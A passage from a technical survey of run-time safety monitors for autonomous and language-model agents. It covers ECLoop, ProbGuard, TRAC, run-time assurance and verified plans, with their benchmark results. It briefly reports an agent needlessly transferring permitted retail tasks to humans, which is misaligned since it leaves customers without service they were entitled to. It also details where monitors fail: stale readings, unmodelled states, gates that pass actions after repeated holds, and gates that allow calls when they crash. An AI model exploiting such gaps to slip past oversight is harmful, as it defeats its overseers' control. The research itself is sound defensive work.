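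### Periodic, event-triggered and per-action checks

CIRCA's checks run periodically, so they detect changes that happen while the agent is doing nothing, and they limit how late the agent can notice them. They use the same resources whether or not anything happens. Costantini and colleagues let a designer set a different frequency for each constraint. In their example, an ambulance must arrive within 30 minutes, and the agent checks every 3 minutes. It may therefore notice an arrival up to 3 minutes late. That delay hardly matters if the agent only has to record the arrival, but it could matter a great deal if a patient's treatment depends on it.

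An event-triggered check runs when the system where a change occurs reports it, so it uses few resources when little is changing. The insurance controller that cancels an approval when a new damage estimate arrives works this way. But if the estimate never reaches the controller, the approval stands, and there is no sign of whether the message was lost or never sent.

Event-triggered systems can also receive too many events at once. Musliner and colleagues discuss PRS, an event-driven reasoning system that can be guaranteed to detect every event within a fixed time if events do not come too often. However, new events can interrupt its response to an earlier one, so it is not guaranteed to finish that response by a deadline.

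A per-action check runs just before the agent acts, so it uses a fresh reading and uses no resources while the agent is idle. It suits constraints that only the agent's own actions can break, such as a rule against deleting the last copy of a file. In these cases, the agent can wait for the check to finish before acting. But a per-action check cannot detect that other programs are filling the disk while the agent waits for its next instruction.

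The disk agent could use all three. It would look up the backup before each deletion, measure the disk every 15 minutes and stop at once if the user revoked its access. It would also need to check the user's current permissions at intervals, in case the revocation message got lost.

### Latency and cost in language-model agents

In agents built on language models, the longest part of the sense/act gap is usually the model's processing time. *Atomicity for Agents* explains that after a browser agent captures a page, the model has to interpret it and choose an action. This can involve several prompts, a long context and calls to other tools, so the delay can last seconds or longer.

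A rule-based gate such as AgentSpec's needs only milliseconds, so engineers can run it after the model has chosen an action, when the reading will have the least time to go out of date. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes this for browsers, with a check for relevant changes to the page immediately before the click. If the judge is a language model and takes seconds to reach a verdict, the facts it is judging can change in the meantime, and the gate may need another quick reading afterwards.

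Even a very short gap does not give the kind of proof that Musliner and colleagues wanted, because a web page's owner or an attacker can change the page at any moment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that Lilienthal and Hong's three remedies for tool-calling agents (rewriting requests, monitoring call sequences and combining calls) together only reduced the share of executed runs with such a gap from 12 to 8 per cent.

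Like CIRCA, however, their monitor does the slow reasoning in advance. A language model labels the risky pairs of tools before the agent starts, so during the run an ordinary program only has to compare each proposed call with the labeled pairs.

### Requiring evidence before an edit

Besides acting on readings that are too old, an agent can act without having taken a reading at all. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that change a function before looking at the other code that calls it. Their system, ECLoop, holds back an edit until the agent's trace contains the observations that would justify it.

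At the start of a task, a language model reads the bug description and an outline of the code, then proposes what the agent should inspect before each kind of edit and before submitting its work. An ordinary program turns these proposals into conditions it can test, and discards any it cannot convert. Some conditions become specific only when the agent proposes an edit. If the edit changes a function, for instance, the program looks up which other functions call it and searches the trace for evidence that the agent has viewed those callers.

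Write C for the set of conditions. For a proposed edit a after trace h, the missing evidence is:

- U(a, h) = {c ∈ C : c applies to a, and h does not satisfy c}

If U is empty, the edit goes ahead. Otherwise ECLoop holds the edit and gives the agent a list of what is missing. The agent can read files, search the code and run diagnostic commands without restriction, so the gate never blocks the observations needed to pass it. Testing the conditions does not require a language model.

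Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on 500 real software problems, with two models and two agent programs. The costs include the initial call that writes the conditions.

| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Change in tokens | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% | −10.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% | −6.1% |
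| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% | −5.3% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% | −1.5% |

The price of running a model depends largely on how many tokens, or units of text, it reads and writes. The checks saved more than they cost, apparently because the agents spent less effort on unproductive changes. In the configuration with the largest gain, the average cost of a task fell from 4.7 to 4.2 cents. Xu and colleagues did not report how long the agents took, so the effect on waiting time is unknown. The gains were smaller for the stronger model and might be smaller still for a better one.

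Part of the benefit came from blocking edits rather than only advising the agent. On 100 of the problems, the full system with GPT-5-mini solved 68. It solved 58 when it couldn't hold an edit, 63 without the advice about missing evidence, and 58 when a plain English summary replaced the separate conditions. On all 500 problems, Xu and colleagues also tried asking each model to review and revise its finished work, and both did slightly worse than when left alone.

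These results measure how many bugs the agents fixed, not how much harm they avoided, and one feature of ECLoop would be unsuitable for a safety gate. After holding the same edit three times, ECLoop records the missing evidence and lets the edit through. That is reasonable for a change that a programmer can reverse, but a gate that did the same for the disk agent would let it delete the archive on the fourth request. Even in the coding tests, ECLoop with GPT-5-mini on mini-swe-agent failed 9 problems that the unaided agent had solved, though it solved 68 that the unaided agent had failed. Xu and colleagues attribute the few such losses to edits that went through after the third hold.

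The conditions can also be wrong or incomplete. The same model writes them and does the work, so it may overlook the same thing both times, and a vague bug report gives it little information. A trace can show that the agent opened a file but not that it understood the contents. The trace may also be out of date, but an old observation is often good enough in a private copy of the code, where little changes except through the agent's own edits. If several agents were editing the same files, each condition would need a limit on the age of the evidence.

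## Noticing unforeseen states and predicting violations

CIRCA's planner sometimes leaves states out of a plan so that the reactions to the remaining states fit the schedule. If one of the omitted states occurs, the agent has no reaction ready and may not detect that it has left the plan. In *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin assume that an agent with limited sensors and computing power will miss anything it has no explicit task of looking for. The plan therefore has to include tests for departures from it, which take time in the same loop as the agent's other reactions.

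Atkins and colleagues extended CIRCA to write such tests automatically and tried them on a simulated F-16 fighter. Flight is demanding because an aircraft, unlike a mobile robot, cannot stop and wait for instructions.

### Dead-end, removed and imminent-failure states

An unhandled state is one for which the current plan has no adequate action. Atkins and colleagues wrote tests for three classes of them.

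In a dead-end state, the agent is safe, but no action in its plan leads to the goal. Suppose the disk agent must confirm a backup before it deletes anything, and the backup server goes offline. If the plan is to wait, the agent does no harm but frees no space. The dead end is "by necessity" if the planner could not find an action that leads to the goal, and "by choice" if such an action exists but the planner did not select it.

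A removed state is one the planner deliberately left out. When the scheduler cannot fit every reaction into the loop, CIRCA drops the least likely changes in the world and plans again. The new plan omits any state that could arise only through a dropped change, along with the reaction that would have kept the agent safe there.

An imminent-failure state is one that the planner classed as unreachable and from which a single change outside the agent's control leads to failure. An aircraft coming in to land with its wheels up is in such a state if nothing in the planner's model could have raised them. The planner can list these states without modeling how the aircraft might get into one, as long as it has a correct list of the changes that lead directly to failure.

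### Learning a short test from examples

These lists of states can be long, and the loop repeats the tests constantly. To avoid comparing the agent's sensor readings with every state, the planner uses ID3, an algorithm that learns a decision tree from positive and negative examples. ID3 picks the feature that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones, divides the examples by that feature's values, and repeats the process on any subset that still contains both kinds.

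| Class | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-end | Reachable states with no path to the goal under the plan | Reachable states with a path to the goal |
| Removed | New states that appear when the planner puts the unlikely changes back | All states in the original plan |
| Imminent-failure | States one change away from failure, except those in the plan | All states in the plan |

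The aircraft's model has seven features, including altitude, heading and landing gear position. Suppose the gear is down in every state in the plan and up in every imminent-failure state. The gear position alone then separates the two groups, so the finished test checks only whether the gear is up.

Such a test is reliable only for states like those in the examples, and it may give either answer for a state that appears in neither group. Atkins and colleagues considered a general test for any state outside the plan, but ID3 would need a list of all the states the model can describe, which could take too long to build. Even the list of imminent-failure states can be very large, because a general condition such as "landing with the gear up" matches many combinations of the other features.

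### Seven flights with faulty landing gear

In each of seven runs, the simulated aircraft flew a circuit and began its final approach before its landing gear unexpectedly went up. The runs differed in whether the planner's model included a way for the gear to go up, whether it included an action to lower the gear again, and whether the new tests were running.

| Run | Gear can go up in the model | Action to lower the gear | State found by the tests | What happened | Outcome |
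|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not relevant | Tests off | Touched down with the gear up | Crashed |
| 2 | Yes | Not relevant | Tests off | Flew straight ahead until the fuel ran out | Crashed |
| 3 | Yes | No | Dead-end by necessity | Circled until the fuel ran out | Crashed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Dead-end by necessity | Circled, and the gear came down by itself | Landed |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Dead-end by choice | Circled and lowered the gear | Landed |
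| 6 | Yes, but unlikely | Yes, but slow | Removed | Circled and lowered the gear | Landed |
| 7 | No | Yes | Imminent-failure | Circled and lowered the gear | Landed |

In run 2, the plan did have the aircraft hold altitude if the gear went up, which would avoid a crash on the runway. But the plan included no way to land after that, and without the tests, nothing prompted the planner to look for one. The planner's model treated holding altitude as safe, although an aircraft can do so only while it has fuel.

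Runs 3 and 4 used the same model and the same tests, so only chance explains why one crashed and the other landed. Detection kept the aircraft in the air longer, but the planner had no action that could fix the gear.

The comparison of runs 1 and 7 is the most informative about unforeseen states. In both, the model contained no way for the gear to go up, so the planner could not predict that it would. In run 7, however, the planner built a test for the gear being up, using its knowledge that landing in that state means failure. The test detected the fault, and the new plan lowered the gear.

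These runs show that the mechanism works on faults that fit its classes, and Atkins and colleagues report similar results for a second emergency, an aircraft on a collision course. But they designed each scenario to produce a particular class, so the runs cannot show what share of real surprises would fall into one of the three classes.

### Missing features and slow replanning

A learned test can use only features that the model contains. If the aircraft's model has no feature for ice on the wings, no test can distinguish a state with ice from one without it. Atkins and colleagues exclude such unmodelled states from their method.

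Detection must also happen early enough for the planner to respond. When a test finds an unhandled state, the real-time subsystem sends the current readings to the planner and keeps running the old plan. The planner works out every state the old plan might lead to in the meantime, then builds a new plan that covers all of them. As with CIRCA's other reactions, the test and the new action must both finish before failure can occur, but here there must also be time to build and load the new plan.

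CIRCA's planner had no time limit for building a plan. For the landing-gear runs, Atkins and colleagues assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway for the new plan to arrive in time, and they call the system's timely reactions coincidental. They suggest limiting planning time or preparing emergency reactions in advance.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

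An engineer who has proved an agent safe can also monitor the assumptions behind the proof. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, an earlier study of their cruise-control program, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) measured how much work such assumptions save and what they can cause a proof to miss.

The program receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. A proof that allows for all 16 combinations at every step takes a long time. Ferrando and colleagues therefore assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions rule out six of the 16.

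They then checked that a car that starts out with the information that it is safe will always eventually either have that information again or be braking. The assumptions reduced the number of states examined in the proof from 4,906 to 1,677, and the time it took from about half an hour to 8 minutes 22 seconds.

Next, they changed the program so that it could not override the driver. The property is false for this version, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the program from ever braking. The proof still succeeds because its assumptions exclude such a driver. In the simulator, however, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The run-time monitor logged an error the moment the driver did this, because it used the same description of the assumptions as the proof.

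An error of this kind means the proof no longer covers what is happening, but harm may not follow. A driver who touches both pedals breaks an assumption and may still be in no danger. Ferrando and colleagues did not try to separate dangerous violations from harmless ones. During testing, a developer can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. On the road, logging the error does not stop the car, and there may be little time to respond.

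Monitoring an assumption can still give earlier warning than monitoring the constraint. In the disk example, a monitor that followed the backup server's log could report the purge at 14:05, a minute before the agent tried to delete the archive.

### Tracking a robot's own assumptions

A robot's software also relies on assumptions about its body and surroundings, for example that its camera images contain little noise and that its wheels drive straight. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, wrote small programs to check each assumption while the robot works, and added checks on its progress, such as its average speed. Their method uses the whole pattern of results to estimate whether the robot will finish its task on time, rather than treating every broken assumption as an alarm.

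The method searches the records of past runs for the moments when the checks gave the most similar results. For each of those moments, it calculates how the time the robot still needed compared with its planner's estimate. Write t for the time already spent, c for the planner's current estimate of the time remaining, and η for the ratio of actual to estimated time in a past run. The predicted total time is:

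- T = t + c × η

Suppose a robot has worked for 100 seconds and its planner expects another 80. Of two equally similar past runs, one took 1.5 times as long as planned and the other took 3 times as long. Scaling the remaining 80 seconds by these ratios gives predicted total times of 220 and 340 seconds. If the limit is 300 seconds, only one of the two predictions is within it, so the estimated chance of success is 0.5.

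Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. The arm's predictor used records of 30 runs and was tested on another 30. In all three tasks, the predictions separated successful runs from failed ones well by halfway through the allotted time. The checks on assumptions were useful much earlier than the checks on progress. When the researchers added camera noise a minute into one run, the estimate based on assumptions fell at once, but the estimate based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well.

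The method made serious errors when conditions differed from those in past runs. In one simulation, the researchers damaged a wheel more severely than in any past run, and the robot drove in circles. The checks detected broken assumptions, but the method kept predicting success for a long time. In another test, a person moved each block as the arm reached for it. The check for moving objects malfunctioned, and no past run included anything similar, so the estimate of success based on assumptions stayed high. The progress checks revealed the problem after 30 to 40 seconds, which is a good reason to use both assumption checks and progress checks.

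Building the self-assessment takes considerable work. It needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the navigation software. The method predicts whether a robot will finish on time, not whether it will cause harm. To use it as a safety monitor, engineers would need records of past runs that ended in violations.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts violations directly. In one example, a household robot may leave a lit stove unattended for at most 10 minutes. The robot starts boiling water, then goes to collect a package from the porch. The danger grows from the moment it leaves the room, but a monitor that waits for the ten-minute mark cannot prevent the violation. ProbGuard (called Pro2Guard in an earlier version) estimates this danger from records of past runs.

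ProbGuard reduces each detailed state to a few yes-or-no answers, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of answers followed another. From these counts it builds a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated chance is about 17 per cent.

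A smaller, invented chain shows how the prediction works. The agent's task ends when it reaches either "done" or "unsafe".

| Current state | Next: safe | Next: risky | Next: unsafe | Next: done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Risky | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Let x be the chance of ever reaching "unsafe" from "safe", and y the chance of ever reaching it from "risky". Each chance is the average of the chances in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each next state is:

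- x = 0.8x + 0.1y
- y = 0.8x + 0.2

The first equation gives x = y/2. Putting this into the second gives y = 0.4y + 0.2, so y = 1/3 and x = 1/6. The chance from "risky" is higher than 0.2 because an agent that returns to "safe" may become risky again.

If the monitor intervenes whenever the chance of reaching "unsafe" is above 0.3, it intervenes in "risky" but not in "safe". With a limit of 0.15, it would intervene in both states, interrupting every task at the first step. ProbGuard's threshold is the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe, so a 0.3 limit on the chance of reaching "unsafe" corresponds to a threshold of 0.7. A higher threshold makes ProbGuard stricter.

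ProbGuard can also predict missed deadlines. For the rule that a car must move off within 10 seconds of a green light, it adds a countdown to the state. Running out of time then becomes another unsafe state, and the calculation stays the same.

The chain does not change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate all the probabilities beforehand and look them up as needed. In the household tests, a check took less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states, whereas a new calculation took 430 milliseconds on average.

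### ProbGuard's results at different thresholds

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated language model. They recorded 30 runs of each task to build the chains. When the chance of staying safe fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the robot or added a warning to the language model's instructions.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
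|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe behaviour but cut the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warnings at the same threshold preserved most of the completed tasks but left about a third of the unsafe behaviour.

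Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and uses no language model. They measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the monitor first warned of it. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with three less than a second ahead. The 0.01-second warning was useless in practice, since a check takes about 0.1 seconds in this system.

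A threshold of 0.7 increased the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate rose to 100 per cent, so a warning could not distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. Even at 0.5, the rate was 75 per cent, so the result at 0.3 is the relevant one for a practical system.

The researchers compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close a car's speed, distances and other readings are to breaking a rule. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's least sensitive setting in six of the seven scenarios, but earlier than the most sensitive setting in only two. Without false-alarm rates for REDriver, we cannot tell from this comparison which monitor is better.

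Thirty runs are also too few for the statistical guarantee the method can offer in principle. The researchers calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to be 95 per cent confident that a driving estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. They present their tests as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data and do not claim to have certified the chains.

### Sampling the agent's next steps

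A monitor can also predict violations without records of past runs by having the agent's language model generate several possible continuations. The TRAC system in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses this approach.

TRAC divides monitoring between a labeller and an ordinary program. The labeller, which may be a language model, identifies which relevant events have just happened. The program then rewrites the rule so that it describes only what remains to be done. For example, the rule "at some point, pick up a package and later put it down" becomes "at some point, put it down" once the agent has picked up the package. If the rewriting reduces a rule to "false", the agent has broken it.

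Alamdari and colleagues chose this division because language models often lose track of long sequences. They gave models invented logs and asked whether one event had eventually followed another. Smaller models started making mistakes when the events were about 10 steps apart, and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this simple rule well at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but were less accurate with a more complex rule. In a separate test on real agents' logs, TRAC with a small model as its labeller found violations more accurately than much larger models judging the logs alone. The larger models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones might narrow the difference.

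To predict a violation, TRAC samples continuations over the next three steps and tests each one against what remains of the rule. It estimates the risk as the share of continuations that break the rule. If the risk reaches a threshold, TRAC can choose the best of five new outputs, remind the agent of the rule, or use the output of a second copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these three interventions in text-based simulations of truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments, with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate, and the agents' task scores did not fall significantly. These results support prediction in general but do not identify one intervention that engineers could rely on everywhere.

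The labeller limits how accurate the predictions can be. In the tests on agents' logs, language models labelled events with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy in the science simulation but only 77 to 79 per cent in the truck simulation. The program's reasoning about a rule is sound only when the labels are correct. If the labeller misses a delivery, for instance, a completed duty could look unfinished.

The horizon also affects the threshold. In the invented chain, the chance of reaching "unsafe" within three steps is 0.036 from "safe" and 0.216 from "risky". A monitor that looked three steps ahead with a limit of 0.3 would therefore never intervene, even though the chance of eventually reaching "unsafe" from "risky" is 1/3. Looking further ahead would help, but each extra step needs more output from the language model, while ProbGuard only has to look up a number.

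TRAC's samples also contain no new input from the environment. In the disk agent example, TRAC could predict that the agent would try to delete the archive, but not that the backup server would purge the copy first.

### When behaviour departs from the recorded runs

ProbGuard's predictions become less accurate the more the current run differs from the recorded ones. Suppose a developer updates the language model behind the agent in the invented chain, and "risky" now leads to "unsafe" half the time and back to "safe" the other half. The true chances of reaching "unsafe" rise to 1/3 from "safe" and 2/3 from "risky". Both are above the limit of 0.3, so the monitor should now intervene in both states. But it still uses the old figure of 1/6 for "safe" and does nothing there. ProbGuard does not update its chain while monitoring, so the error would last until engineers recorded new runs.

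Samples from the agent's current model, as in TRAC, would reflect such an update immediately. This is an advantage over a stored chain when developers change models often, but sampling still doesn't detect changes in the environment.

Rare events cause errors even when nothing has changed. An event that happens in one run in 20 has about a 21 per cent chance of not appearing in 30 recorded runs. In the driving tests, ProbGuard used plain counts, which give any unrecorded change of state a probability of zero. Its other method adds one to the count of every change of state that the engineers consider possible. If a state has three possible successors and appears 20 times in the records, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4 per cent. The monitor then no longer treats that change as impossible, but the 4 per cent comes from the formula, so the true chance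 could be very different.

Recording more runs does not help if the states omit something important. Suppose the household robot's states include whether it is away from a lit stove but not for how long. The chain then gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover this kind of error. Atkins and colleagues met the same limit with unmodelled features.

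Engineers can detect some of these shifts with further tests. If a combination of answers never occurred in the recorded runs, the monitor can report an unhandled state instead of returning a probability. A shift among familiar states is harder to detect, but the monitor can count how often each state follows another and compare the counts with the chain's predictions. In the invented example, the old chain predicts that "risky" will lead back to "safe" in 80 of every 100 visits, but the updated agent would return in only about 50. However, each missing return is a visit that ended in "unsafe", so this test would reveal the change only after the agent had caused harm.

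## Responding when a check fails

A response to a failed check is adequate only if the system stays safe for as long as the response takes. When a gate blocks the deletion of an archive's only copy, the disk agent can wait for hours without harming the files, but an aircraft heading for the ground has only seconds to change course.

| Response | When it is safe | Time it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
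| Block, and let the agent choose again | A short delay does no harm | Milliseconds to block, often seconds for a language model to choose | The agent repeats the blocked action or gives up |
| Substitute a safe action | A program can work out a safe action from the current state | Usually milliseconds | The agent carries on as if its own action had worked |
| Replan | The old plan keeps the system safe in the meantime | Seconds or more, often with no upper limit | The new plan relies on the same wrong model |
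| Switch to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can still recover | The switch plus the recovery manoeuvre | The switch comes too late |
| Ask a person | The system can wait for an answer | Seconds to days | Nobody answers, or the answer is wrong |
| Stop | The current state is safe to leave as it is | Almost none in software, a braking distance in a vehicle | The agent leaves dangerous work half done |

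### Blocking and substituting

Blocking an action is more useful if the agent is told why. If the gate reports that it found no backup, the disk agent can copy the archive to tape and propose the deletion again. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) describe an airline agent that tried to change a booking before confirming the customer's identity. The rejection named the missing step, so the agent asked for the customer's details and then made the change within the policy. But Dantas and colleagues warn that a blocked agent may violate the constraint another way.

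A gate can instead replace the proposed action. In a vehicle, a filter can take the main controller's proposed input, u_des, and pass on the closest input that keeps the vehicle safe, u_act. For example, it might replace a dangerously sharp turn with a gentler one.

Substituting a safer action is harder in software, where actions such as deletion rarely have a useful partial version. Suppose an agent tries to delete an archive to free disk space, and a gate instead moves it to a quarantine folder on the same disk. The data survives, but the disk is as full as before. Unless the gate reports the change, the agent may conclude that the archive was smaller than expected and start deleting other files.

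### Trying another plan

Building a new plan can take longer than the situation allows. In the landing-gear runs, the aircraft could only circle while CIRCA's planner worked. An agent with several prewritten plans for the same goal can switch between them much faster.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents work this way. Each one stores what it believes, the goals it is pursuing and a library of plans for reaching them. Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, let programmers attach a safety shield to a plan. The shield is a monitor that tests every command in the plan against a rule. If a command would break the rule, the shield:

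1. stops the command
2. reverses the plan's earlier actions, starting with the latest, using a list of opposite actions from the programmer
3. tries to reach the goal with a plan it has not yet used.

If no untried plan remains, the goal fails, and the agent runs the programmer's own failure plan if there is one.

Ferrando and Cardoso give the example of a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The shortest route to its last barrel passes a waypoint where high radiation breaks the shield's rule, so the rover drives back to its starting point and takes a longer route. It discovers the radiation only when it arrives at the waypoint, so the shield shortens the exposure but does not prevent it. Driving back does not undo the dose it has already received. Many software actions, such as sending an email, have no opposite action. Ferrando and Cardoso accept that an agent has fewer alternatives,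 or none, when its actions cannot be reversed.

A later design pauses the plan instead of abandoning it. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso describe an assistant that is booking a dentist's appointment for three o'clock when its user reports a conflict at that time. The shield suspends the booking and generates a condition for resuming it, namely that the conflict disappears. When the user's other engagement is cancelled, the booking resumes.

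Suspension suits temporary problems, but a booking would stay suspended if the conflict never disappeared. The method also assumes that the agent can observe every relevant event. Finally, suspension does not undo what has already happened. For example, the assistant in the published program sends its request to the dentist about a second before the conflict arises, and suspending the booking does not withdraw the request.

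### Switching to a simpler controller

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to the cockpit's voice warnings or the instructor's radio calls (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2022). An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

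Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, flies the aircraft. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and hands control to a simpler backup when necessary. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without analysing the main controller, so they do not have to repeat that work when the main controller changes.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a constraint, while the backup can still prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, C_A, which contains every state that breaks no constraint now, from a smaller safe set, C_S. Under a given controller, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it:

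- if x(t₀) ∈ C_S, then x(t) ∈ C_S for every t ≥ t₀

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres a second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything. But it is outside the safe set, because even with full braking it would hit the wall at 10 metres a second. If detecting the danger and applying the brakes takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres, so the monitor must intervene at least 50 metres from the wall.

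Delay can also give the monitor an outdated position for the vehicle. Cano Córdoba and Palmisano (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, design shields that stay safe under the worst delay their model allows, and test them in a driving simulator. The main controller may also fail again during recovery. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) drops an earlier assumption that this will not happen, so its shields can still recover when failures arrive close together.

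The aviation standard ASTM F3269 allows an aircraft to operate only in conditions for which it has a workable backup. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the draft of the standard's second edition in *ASTM F3269*. Under the draft, engineers must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup, called a recovery function, that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the main controller will operate, such as a particular speed or sensor range. If either is missing, they must build it or rule out operation in that condition. The backup may perform worse than the main controller, but engineers must develop it to the level of assurance that the main controller's job requires.

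This approach is less suitable for most language-model agents. Levelling the wings and climbing is a good response to many mistakes near the ground, but no single simple action can fix every mistake with a customer's account. Even for aircraft, the guarantee depends on the model used to calculate the safe set. If the aircraft loses more height in a pull-up than the model predicts, the monitor may intervene too late.

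### Asking a person or stopping

A request for approval is safe only if the system can wait for the answer. The disk agent could leave the archive alone overnight, but the F-16 could not wait for its unconscious pilot to respond to its warnings. The facts can also change during a long wait, so the gate should check for the backup again before the agent acts on the approval.

An agent can also ask for human help too often. He et al. found that Claude Opus 4.6, working without a monitor, passed 23 of 114 retail tasks to a human. In one of these, a customer wanted to exchange an item. The agent identified the customer, found the order and looked up the product, then transferred the case instead of making the exchange. The transfer protects the customer's account from a wrong change, but it moves the work to a person without making that person better able to judge it.

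Stopping is usually safe for the disk agent because its files stay as they are between actions, but it is less safe halfway through a job. If the agent had turned off the nightly backup while it moved some files, stopping before the agent turned it on again would leave the whole disk without new backups.

Machines that can stand still may need to finish an action before they stop. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that is carrying a mug when a monitor bars it from an area. One fallback is to put the mug down, but this requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it. Before the robot continues, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the task is still worth doing. If any of these conditions isn't met, the robot may need help or have to end the task.

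The right response for an aircraft depends on whether it is on the ground or in the air. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along the ground. The backup system can let it continue, slow it down or halt it. One of its requirements is to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. An aircraft in the air can't halt, so the backup system has to be able to fly it.

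### When every proposed action is rejected

If a gate rejects everything an agent proposes, the system needs a default. S-Assess raises an exception and leaves the decision to the agent or a person. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the gate rejected up to three proposals in a row and then let the last one through, even if it broke the policy. This kept the experiment moving, but a safety gate with the same default would only delay an agent that kept proposing unsafe actions.

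The agents reached that limit in 28 of 1,980 runs. Each of those runs was rejected all three times for the same reason, so more attempts would probably not have helped. When Sah and colleagues counted these runs as failures, only one completed task was lost, so refusing to give in would have made almost no difference to the number of tasks completed, at least on these tasks.

A gate also needs a default for when it fails. The programs tested in *Reason Less, Verify More* allow a call if the gate crashes, so that a programming error does not block legitimate work. For an irreversible action, such as deleting the last copy of a file, blocking the call is safer.

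When an agent faces a deadline or controls a moving vehicle, doing nothing may itself break a constraint. Engineers then have to keep the agent out of states where every option is unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of states control invariant if, from each state in it, some available input keeps the system inside the set. A monitor that keeps a car in such a set of safe states always has an action it can allow, as long as the model of the system is right. A monitor that tests only for present violations would let the car drive to 30 metres from a wall even if full braking could no longer prevent a crash.

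### Using a verified plan after a block

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built for tool-calling agents, addresses the same problem by preparing the alternatives in advance. A language model drafts formal rules from the organisation's policy and tool descriptions, and people correct the draft. For each task, the model then writes a plan with steps joined by conditions. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every path through the plan before the agent calls a tool.

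Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less, and otherwise refuses. The verifier makes three kinds of check. Write Σ for everything known at a given step, g for the condition on a branch, and P for what a tool requires of its inputs:

- every call meets its tool's requirements: Σ ∧ g ⇒ P
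- the plan cannot get stuck: Σ ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ
- every path from start to finish obeys the policy rules.

The two branches in the example cover every possible booking time, so the plan passes the second check. If the branches had read "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have left the agent with no next step. But the plan fails the third check, because the policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not already flown. The verifier reports the missing step, and the model repairs the plan. If the plan still fails after eight attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

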